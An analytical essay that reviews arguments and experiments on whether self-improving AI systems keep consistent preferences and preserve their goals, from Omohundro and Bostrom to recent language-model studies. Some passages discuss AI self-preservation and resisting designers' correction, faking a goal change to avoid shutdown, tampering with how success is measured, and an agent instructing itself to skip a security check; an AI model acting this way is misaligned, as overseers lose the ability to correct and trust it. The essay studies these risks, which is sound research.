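The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Omohundro thought this was reasonable because a system might be forced to choose between any two outcomes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that agents can leave some outcomes unranked without exposing themselves to losses. Suppose an agent prefers being in Palo Alto with $100 to being there with $99, but has no preference between either of these and being in Berkeley with $100. The agent has no ranking of the two cities, and a dollar is too little to make it prefer one. If it valued them equally, it would prefer Berkeley with $100 to Palo Alto with $99.

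Such an agent can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose it is in Palo Alto with $100, and someone offers it a free trip to Berkeley and then a trip back for $1. Without this rule, it may accept both and end up in Palo Alto with $99, which it likes less than where it started. If it follows the rule, it may still go to Berkeley, but it then refuses the trip back because it has already turned down Palo Alto with $100. As long as it can decline any trade, nobody can lead it step by step to something worse than it gave up.

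The agent has to remember which options it turned down, but that is easy for a computer. This rebuts Omohundro's defence of completeness, because an agent can be forced to choose without preferring any of the options, and it can choose arbitrarily without wasting anything.

A better reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences can make it miss gains. Suppose that a system has one part that values speed and another that values safety, and that it acts only when both agree. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets. One is worth 3 to the first part and −1 to the second, and the other reverses these values. The system will refuse either offer, because one part would lose. If both parts had agreed before the toss to accept either offer, each would have expected a gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. A self-improving system might therefore build in such an agreement. It would then trade speed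 against safety at a fixed rate, as a utility maximiser does.

This restores some of Omohundro's conclusion, but only for a system that expects such offers and can commit itself. Even that system has no similar reason to fill gaps that will never affect its choices. Designers may also want to leave some gaps. Thornley has suggested that a system with no preference about when people shut it down would be safer than one that ranked every possibility.

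### Whether a utility function rules anything out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we learn very little from knowing that a system maximises expected utility unless we also know what its utility function can be about. Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories of the world. For example, we can describe a robot that does nothing but twitch as maximising a function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others.

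The same reasoning applies to the agent that drives between three cities. If it values driving in circles, its money is well spent. Omohundro defined waste from the agent's own point of view, so we can call the trips wasteful only if we assume that the agent cares about its location and its money, not the journey.

Defenders of the argument can accept this and say that the assumption is fair for any AI worth worrying about. People build powerful systems to get results, such as a cured disease or a finished chip design, and are unlikely to spend billions of dollars on one that produces none. A system that is very good at getting results must choose many of its actions for their effects on the future, and such a system can waste money, time and energy.

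I think that reply would be enough if a system cared only about results. But it could also care about its own conduct.

The phone assistant's rule against revealing another customer's data governs its actions, whatever the results. An agent can follow such a rule with perfect consistency even when breaking it would solve more problems, so removing inconsistencies would not remove the rule. How much weight a system gives to results, compared with how it gets them, depends on its training or design and cannot be inferred from the theorem.

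### Why a system would improve itself at all

Another objection is that self-improvement is an action, so a system needs a motive for it. A chess program that searches only through chess moves will never consider rewriting its own code, however well it plays. Omohundro answers that he is describing systems that compare all the actions open to them. Improving itself makes such a system better at reaching its goals for the rest of its existence, so it needs no separate instruction to improve.

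This answer works well for long projects but poorly for short ones. Suppose an upgrade takes two hours and makes an agent 25% faster. A job that would have taken *T* hours then takes 2 + 0.8*T* hours, including the upgrade, so upgrading saves time only if the job would have taken more than ten hours. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind would delay the milk.

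Omohundro also added the condition that removing inconsistencies must not be "too expensive in terms of resources". An agent that expects a loop in its preferences to waste resources only once in ten years may have better uses for them than searching all its preferences for loops. Intelligent humans often know that their preferences conflict, yet rarely resolve all the conflicts. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, includes "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses of the theory. However, people cannot rewrite their own brains, so the human case is only partly relevant to a system that can edit itself.

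AI systems do not need their own motive for self-improvement, because companies already tell them to do AI research. But this weakens the link between self-improvement and consistent goals, since Omohundro's mechanism works only if the system judges changes by its own preferences. An agent told to raise a benchmark score will fix the inconsistencies that lower the score and may leave the rest.

Even then, those preferences may not determine the repair. The agent with circular preferences could drop any one of its three preferences. If it stopped preferring Palo Alto to Berkeley, Berkeley would become its favourite city, and dropping one of the others would make San Francisco or Palo Alto its favourite. All three repairs stop the waste, so an observer who knew the agent would become consistent still could not predict where it would end up living.

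### What random desires favour

Bostrom argues that because certain things would be useful to an agent, the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow argues that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most people do not try to become billionaires because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. To predict what an agent will pursue, we also need to know the drawbacks and the alternatives.

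Gallow then tests the thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow assigns each possible outcome a random value, independent of the others, so that no outcome is more desirable than another on average. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to calculate more digits of π and the other is to seize humanity's resources. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has three or more options.

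Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, but an uncertain option rarely does, because its value is an average over many outcomes. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of Sia choosing three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

She also favours options that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize now or wait and choose among four others. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits 80% of the time. The third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that commits her to a third outcome. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times in three.

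Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. A preference for more choices need not favour survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either end the game with her survival guaranteed or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

These results weaken the claim that we can expect a superintelligence to seek resources even if we know nothing about its goals. They are less informative about real systems, whose desires are unlikely to be random in Gallow's sense. If Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, we can infer nothing about how she feels about a world with a million and one. An AI trained to make paperclips would probably like both, and more steel would help it make them. Gallow accepts that training for a task may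 make a desire to perform it more likely, but sets this aside for the sake of argument.

Omohundro attributed his drives only to agents that could achieve their goals better with more resources. Gallow's work suggests that this condition excludes far more of the possible goals than Omohundro thought. Finding out whether it excludes many of the goals that developers are likely to produce requires empirical work on training, as Gallow also concludes.

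### Consistency in language models

Researchers have begun to measure whether existing models have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders.

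They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))), where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the average utility of *x* is 1 higher than that of *y* and both spreads are 1, the formula gives a probability of about 76% for choosing *x*. The better the formula predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the more consistent the preferences are.

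The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a loop like the one between the three cities, compared with the 25% we would expect if a model tossed a coin for each pair. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to the average value of their possible results. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

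None of these models had rewritten itself, so this is not evidence for Omohundro's mechanism. If the finding is right, consistent preferences can emerge from ordinary training, and a superintelligence might have them by either route. The larger the models were, the more similar their preferences were, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

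That last result depends heavily on the question's format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The forced choice may have revealed a slight leaning that the neutral option concealed, or it may have created a ranking where there was none. Either way, it is misleading to describe the model as willing to sacrifice ten people for one.

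*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar effect across 24 models. When asked to state their preferences and allowed to answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends, the models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues had taken large models' decisiveness as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a gap in its preferences, so the test can't distinguish a complete set of preferences from one like Thornley's.

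Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test of consistency. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A consistent model that prefers a modest improvement to some alternative should also prefer a large improvement to it. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But when they compared all seven versions with the same other outcome, their support for the versions held steady or rose at every step in only 59.5% of cases.

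A curve fails this test if it has even one small dip, and most of the curves did rise overall. But a dip that changes the model's choice creates a loop, in which the model prefers version five to version four, version four to the alternative, and the alternative to version five. Mazeika and colleagues may have found few loops because they compared very different outcomes, which are easier to rank consistently.

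Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which support never fell, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
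| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Five of the six models were more consistent when they could reason, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model gained the most. This fits Omohundro's idea that a system can find inconsistencies by thinking, though reasoning about one answer is very different from a system redesigning its own preferences. The sixth model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, became less consistent. The gains were small on religion and personal freedom, where the models were already least consistent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in what people have written.

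A consistent ranking might also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the preference test on seven newer models. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of held-out choices, which supports the original finding. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

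Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the models were urged to try hard. The models did respond to some consequences, because their work got worse when success was tied to a plainly harmful cause.

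Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent answers are not evidence that its preferences motivate it elsewhere. The experiment does not show that those preferences never matter, because a trained assistant may do its best on any acceptable task regardless of the prize, and its preferences could still influence its choice between two plans. But Omohundro's drives require preferences that guide action in general, and the evidence that current models have these is much weaker than the evidence that they answer questions consistently.

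### Whether a consistent system would also be ethical

Omohundro left the content of a system's goals open. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that consistency might help to determine that content. He starts from the point that any complex goal is hard to write down. If a company tells an AI to maximise paperclips, it leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody is left to use. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the system has to work out for itself what its final goal is.

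Learning a goal requires a standard for judging it. If the system corrects its paperclip goal by some deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the system can aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together and treating all of them as open to revision.

Petersen then argues that a system planning for the future must coordinate its goals with those of its later versions. Because software can copy, split and merge, there may be no sharp line between a later version of the system and a separate successor. Petersen thinks the system must also reconcile its goals with those of its human designers. They set its goal, so it should treat their purposes as relevant to what the goal means, and it would see that they wanted paperclips that people could use. But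 the designers' goals also came from other people. With no clear place to stop, the system would eventually be trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen considers close to ethical reasoning.

The obvious counterexample is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who consistently seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not rule this out, and also relies on the claim that a superintelligence would see no deep boundary between itself and others. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can be used against that claim too, since a system could understand that such boundaries are blurred and still plan only to make paperclips.

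Petersen responds that the line between final and instrumental goals is blurred when a goal is complex. He returns to the man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man would book a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little money, then try to cancel it when Tuesday came. To carry out his plan, he would have to hire thugs to drag him to the hospital. His odd goal makes him a poor planner, so perhaps intelligence does rule out some goals. But an agent could pursue useless paperclips every day of the week without this kind of conflict.

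The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a system will adopt its predecessor's purposes once it learns about them. People who learn what natural selection favoured rarely adopt it as their goal, and a superintelligence could likewise treat its designers' wishes as a fact about its history. It would give those wishes weight only if doing so already followed from its goals, for example because training had taught it to interpret instructions by their purpose.

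Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He also allows an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify one kind of paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the system would have nothing to learn about its goal and no reason to consult anyone else's goals.

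## Whether goals survive self-modification in theory

Petersen's superintelligence would keep revising its goal until the goal fitted with everyone else's. Bostrom instead expected a superintelligence to try to keep its final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He called this instrumental aim goal-content integrity. The same reasoning gives an agent a reason to make sure its successors share its goals.

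Suppose the phone company's assistant has the final goal that customers' problems get settled, and it can replace itself with either of two successors. One has the same goal and would settle 1,000 problems a day. The other could settle 3,000, but it wants short calls, so it would hang up on difficult customers and settle only 400. The assistant judges both by its current goal and picks the first. The second would be satisfied with its short calls, but the assistant has no reason to count that in the successor's favour.

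This applies only to final goals. The assistant should drop an instrumental goal, such as getting access to account histories, as soon as it finds a quicker way to settle problems. Bostrom also thought that for software, which can easily copy itself or move to another computer, keeping final goals would be more fundamental than survival. An AI might therefore accept being deleted if a better successor shared its goals, but resist a small edit that changed them.

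Having a reason to preserve a goal does not make an agent able to preserve it.

### When an agent would change its own goals

Bostrom named four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. In one, a goal takes up too much memory. Suppose part of an agent's utility function uses a hundredth of its memory and would matter only if a particular comet hit the Earth. The agent may expect to achieve more, by its own standards, if it deletes that part and uses the memory for something else. In another, the agent has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts out of compassion.

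Other agents can also give an agent reasons to change its final goals. They may prefer that it had different goals, and it could change its goals to satisfy or frustrate that preference. It might also change its goals because others use them to predict what it will do, which Bostrom called social signalling. For example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain will miss good deals, so it might make keeping its word a final goal and let others verify the change.

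Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström worked out the bargaining case using an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The AI could promise to consider their welfare, but once it was safe it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its original goal, and a 90% chance of surviving to make 500 if it changes that goal. The change raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 450, so it is worthwhile even by the standard of the original goal.

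Behaving better while keeping its goal would not get the AI the same benefit if others respond to the goal itself and can at least partly observe it. If the AI could fake the change convincingly, that would be better for it than actually changing. The AI also has a reason to change its goal only if it depends on how others treat it, so one that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would probably keep its goals.

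A series of such bargains can leave an agent with a goal it would never have accepted at the start. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating make up for losing every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser approved both changes and ended up with a goal opposed to its original one. It could have protected itself by adding a rule against any change that was bad by its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

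### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that a rational agent would preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved that whether it does depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it gets a utility between 0 and 1, depending on whether its moves are legal and who wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that rewrites its utility function to give 1 whatever happens. The AI discounts future utility by a factor γ per step, so a utility of *u* at every step is worth *u* + γ*u* + γ²*u* + … = *u*/(1 − γ), or 10*u* when γ = 0.9.

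Suppose the agent averages 0.5 per step when it tries to win and would average 0.1, by the original measure, after it stopped caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, each of which values typing the command differently. The figures in the table ignore the one step it takes to type the command.

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
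|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have at the time | Either its present or its rewritten self | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its rewritten self | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy that satisfaction, and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent does not realise that the command will affect its later moves, so it sees no difference between the two options and may damage itself by accident.

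Only the realistic agent preserves its goal. It foresees that its rewritten self would play chess badly, and it counts this as a loss because it judges the outcome by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first version chooses perfectly, every later version will act as well as the first would have, as measured by the first version's utility function. At each step of the proof, a successor that would act worse in some situation it might face is less valuable to choose, so a perfect chooser picks another one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already proved something similar for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The later result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

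An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes its designers made in specifying them. If the designers want to correct the utility function, the realistic agent will resist for the same reason it refused to type the command. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want may rewrite itself to stop learning. Designers might avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal, such as doing what people want, and having it learn only what that involves. Its beliefs about the goal could then improve without the goal changing.

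The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with how success is measured. A realistic agent won't replace the goal of winning at chess with an easier one, but if its goal refers to the result the chess program reports, it may alter the program so that it always reports a win.

### What small errors of choice can do

Real agents do not choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) replaces Everitt and colleagues' perfect agent with one whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to a small amount, ε. If this agent can't modify itself, it never loses more than ε from any point onwards. If it can, its loss may grow to as much as ε/γ^(*t*−1) by step *t*, where γ is the discount factor, until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

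This happens because of discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9, so the most an agent can get is 10, and its margin of error ε is 0.1, or 1% of that. The agent considers a successor that will behave perfectly until step 45 and then achieve nothing for ever. The loss is 10 when measured from step 45, but only 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, when measured from step 1, which is within the margin of error. An agent that could not modify itself would still choose well at step 45, but the self-modifying agent may already have replaced itself with this successor.

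With γ = 0.99 and an error that is again 1% of the maximum, a total loss becomes possible at step 460. An agent that cares more about the distant future is therefore safer, but it can still suffer a total loss.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too strong a preference for the near future. By contrast, the losses from these errors do not grow over time. For example, if the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.2 out of a maximum of 10, at both step 1 and step 1,000. The bound stays the same because the agent acts perfectly on its slightly wrong goal and picks successors that do the same.

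These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it, and they do not predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. But the result means we cannot assume that a nearly rational agent will nearly preserve its goals. It also suggests that human designers who specify a goal slightly wrongly may do less long-term damage than an AI that is slightly careless about its successors.

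### How a small risk in each generation adds up

Even a small risk of losing a value in each generation can become large over a long chain of successors. Suppose a value such as honesty has probability *p* of surviving each generation, independently of what happened before, and never returns once lost. The chance that it survives *n* generations is *p*^*n*. If *p* = 0.99, it survives 100 generations with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If *p* = 0.999, the probability is about 0.90. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, *p* would have to be about 0.9999.

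Checking each new version helps, but it matters what the checker compares it with. Suppose *p* is 0.99 and a check catches nine out of ten versions that lack the value. Whenever it catches one, the developers go back to a version that has the value and try again.

If the check compares each version with its predecessor, a loss gets through with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per generation. The next version then matches its dishonest predecessor and passes. A check against a fixed reference, such as the first version's answers to a set of test questions, has another chance to catch a missed loss in every later generation. With this check, the probability *q* that the current version lacks the value settles at about 0.001, the solution to *q* = 0.1 × (*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)).

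| Chance that the value is present | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Check against the predecessor | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Check against a fixed reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Checking each version against a fixed reference also detects gradual change. If a checker accepts any version that tells at most one more lie per thousand answers than its predecessor, the hundredth version could pass while telling 99 more per thousand than the first. If the checker applied the same limit but compared every version with the first, it would reject any version that told more than one extra lie per thousand.

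Tětek and colleagues' work gives another reason to keep the first version. Whenever that version would still choose nearly as well as possible, switching back to it loses at most ε, measured by the original goal, and may recover far more. In practice, switching back could mean giving up many generations of new abilities, which developers might be unwilling to do.

The figures in the table assume independence, which is doubtful for both the losses and the checks. Successive versions usually come from similar methods, so a method that preserves honesty once will probably do so again. Suppose half of all methods always preserve it and the other half do so with probability 0.98 per generation. The average across methods is still 0.99, but the chance of surviving 100 generations is ½ + ½ × 0.98^100, or 0.57 instead of 0.37. The risk could also shrink as AI systems become better at training successors.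 If it started at 1% and halved with each generation, honesty would have about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

Dependence between checks does more harm. A check that catches 90% of losses may catch nine kinds of dishonesty every time but never catch a tenth. Repeating the check then adds nothing, and the values in the third row of the table fall to those in the second. A more capable system might also recognise the test questions and give the reference answers without being honest elsewhere.

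Self-improvement can even change the checks. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when a system revises how it improves itself, earlier verification results may no longer hold. They also describe an experiment in which a contaminated benchmark led a self-modifying agent to write an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. The calculation treats each generation as an independent draw, but later generations keep inheriting a fault like this until someone finds it.

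### Proof as a way to stop the risk adding up

One response is to require proof instead of tests. When Yudkowsky introduced the draft of his and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), he reasoned that a self-modifying AI should not run a significant separate risk of catastrophe with every change. A statistical test always leaves some risk of this kind. A mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, relying on a thousand proofs is no riskier than relying on one.

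Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, set out in *Gödel Machines*, is the best-known design of this kind. According to his overview *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), its initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware and code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that the user chooses. Part of the software then searches through pairs of candidate programs and proofs. When it finds a valid proof that running the paired program would raise expected utility, the machine runs that program, which may rewrite any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

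The machine must prove that making a change now is better than continuing to search for a different one. Schmidhuber described each rewrite as globally optimal because the proof already accounts for the possibility of finding something better later. The same rule protects the goal, since the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful by the present one. It therefore behaves like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, except that it uses proofs instead of estimates.

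*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, from Sakana AI, calls it impractical to assume that an AI could find these proofs. The system it describes tests its changes instead, which brings back the risk at every step. The tests also measure coding ability rather than goals, and the scores may be a poor guide even to the abilities of later versions. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark scores and how much it can further improve itself.

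### The Löbian obstacle

Even an AI with unlimited computing power would have difficulty using proof to evaluate a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve successors very like themselves, including in their goals, and called them tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms and rules called *T*, that the action is safe. It is trying to build a more capable successor that follows the same policy with the same *T*. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, because it would have little need for a successor whose actions it could work out itself. So it has to reason in general that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe.

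That last step requires the AI to prove, within *T*, that whatever *T* proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. For any statement *X*, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* can prove *X* itself. If *T* could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that every action is safe. So if *T* is free of contradictions, the AI cannot approve the successor, even though the successor's reasoning is just as good as its own.

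The AI can approve a successor with weaker rules. Let *T*₁ be *T* with an added axiom that *T*'s proofs are correct, let *T*₂ add the same assurance about *T*₁, and so on. An AI that uses *T*₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₉₈. After 100 generations, no assurances are left. Each successor might be faster and know more about the world, but it could prove less than its predecessor.

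Logicians have found partial ways around this. One is Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which roughly replaces the number 100 with an unspecified whole number, κ. Each agent relies on κ further levels of trust and its successor needs one fewer, but the rules never give κ a value, so the successor can use the same rules. A comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* confirms that an agent of this kind can always approve another like it, though with a limitation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also avoided the obstacle in some simple settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

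Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up that case in *Understanding Trust*. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent can, without contradicting itself, be 99.9% confident in a successor that reasons as it does. Their agent maximises expected utility by choosing the actions it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

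The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as sketches. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors in these estimates as long as they shrink to zero on average as the agent learns.

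Probabilistic trust solves the logical problem, but not the problem that made Yudkowsky want proofs, which is that small risks add up over many successors. If an agent is rightly 99.9% confident in each successor and the risks are independent, the chance that 100 successors all deserve its confidence is about 0.90.

Some readers doubted that the tiling work had much to do with real AI. One commenter argued that there were so many possible AI designs that research on any single one was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to chess. A program that plays perfectly with infinite computing power is far from a real chess computer, but someone who could not describe even that program would be confused about the game. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little reason to expect the Löbian obstacle to stop a real system. Companies already accept new models without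 proving anything about their goals, and an AI that trained a successor could do the same.

### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

AI systems may not want to build successors if they can't be sure those successors will share their goals. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, has argued that an AI faces the same danger from its successors that people face from AI. A much more capable successor with different goals could displace it or thwart its goals. An AI that understood this and could not solve the alignment problem would have a reason not to improve itself. Recursive self-improvement might then stall without any human effort to stop it.

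In Salib's argument, goal-content integrity, usually cited as a reason to fear AI, becomes a reason for some reassurance. How much depends on what the AI could gain by building a successor. Suppose it can achieve 10 units of its goal as it is, 100 through a successor that shares the goal, and none through a successor that does not. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it will share the goal is above 10%. If the AI's goal is modest, a successor that shares it might achieve only 11 units, and the chance would have to be above about 91%. The argument is therefore weakest for AI systems with ambitious goals, which are the more worrying kind.

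Competition can make self-improvement worthwhile even when the successor is less likely to share the AI's goals. If another company will soon release a stronger system whatever the AI does, refusing to improve no longer secures the 10 units. If refusing would leave it with only 2, a successor with a 3% chance of sharing its goals is the better choice. A defender of Salib could answer that AI systems might agree not to improve themselves, but they would need a way to verify that the others were keeping the agreement.

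An AI can also improve itself without changing its weights, which carries little risk to its goals. Faster chips, better tools or a rewritten harness could make it considerably more capable before it had to train a new network. It might also be better at aligning a successor than people are at aligning it, since it could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself. But it would still have to determine whether the successor shared its goals, and it might not be able to identify those goals exactly.

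A more basic reply is that an AI may not have goals that a successor could threaten. An assistant that cares only about its current task has no reason to object if its successor has different goals. Even an AI that did care about its successor's goals might not notice the danger, since the ability to improve AI systems could arrive before a good understanding of how training affects their goals. Companies also tell AI systems to do research on improving AI. If a system refused, its developers could retrain it or use another. It could instead pretend to cooperate and try to pass its own goals to the successor, and goal-content integrity gives it a reason to do this as well as a reason to refuse.

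Salib's argument is more useful for interpreting a chain of self-improvement that continues. If the AI systems in it cared about their goals and understood the risk, they presumably thought they could preserve those goals well enough or that the risk was worth taking. If they were right that they could preserve them, the final system should want roughly what the first one wanted, including any proxy goals it had picked up in training. If they did not care or did not notice the risk, the survival of the goals would depend on whatever checks people had kept.

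## What experiments on self-modifying and successor models show

Researchers have begun to run small versions of these chains. Most of the experiments leave the model's weights unchanged, although training stores whatever goals a model has in those weights. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a model's answers changed as it improved them over many rounds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own harness.

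| Experiment | What changed | Length | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroganov | The system prompt | Up to 20 rounds, and 101 in one run | Values stated in the prompts |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Answers to set tasks | Up to 20 rounds per task | How much the answers changed, and whether they broke fixed rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | The code around a model | 80 rounds, and 150 in a separate run | Programming scores and, in the longer run, made-up tool use |

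### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov tested six models, each starting from an empty prompt. In every round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations. It then adopted the draft, wrote another or declared that it had finished. Stroganov gave the model no goal in some runs, told it to make itself happier in others, and in the rest told it to make itself better by whatever standard it chose. Each model completed three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54.

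For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of its nine runs, usually from the first prompt the model wrote. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value, even when it had no assigned goal.

The wording was less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sometimes the only reason was brevity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but the model may have been just as helpful as before.

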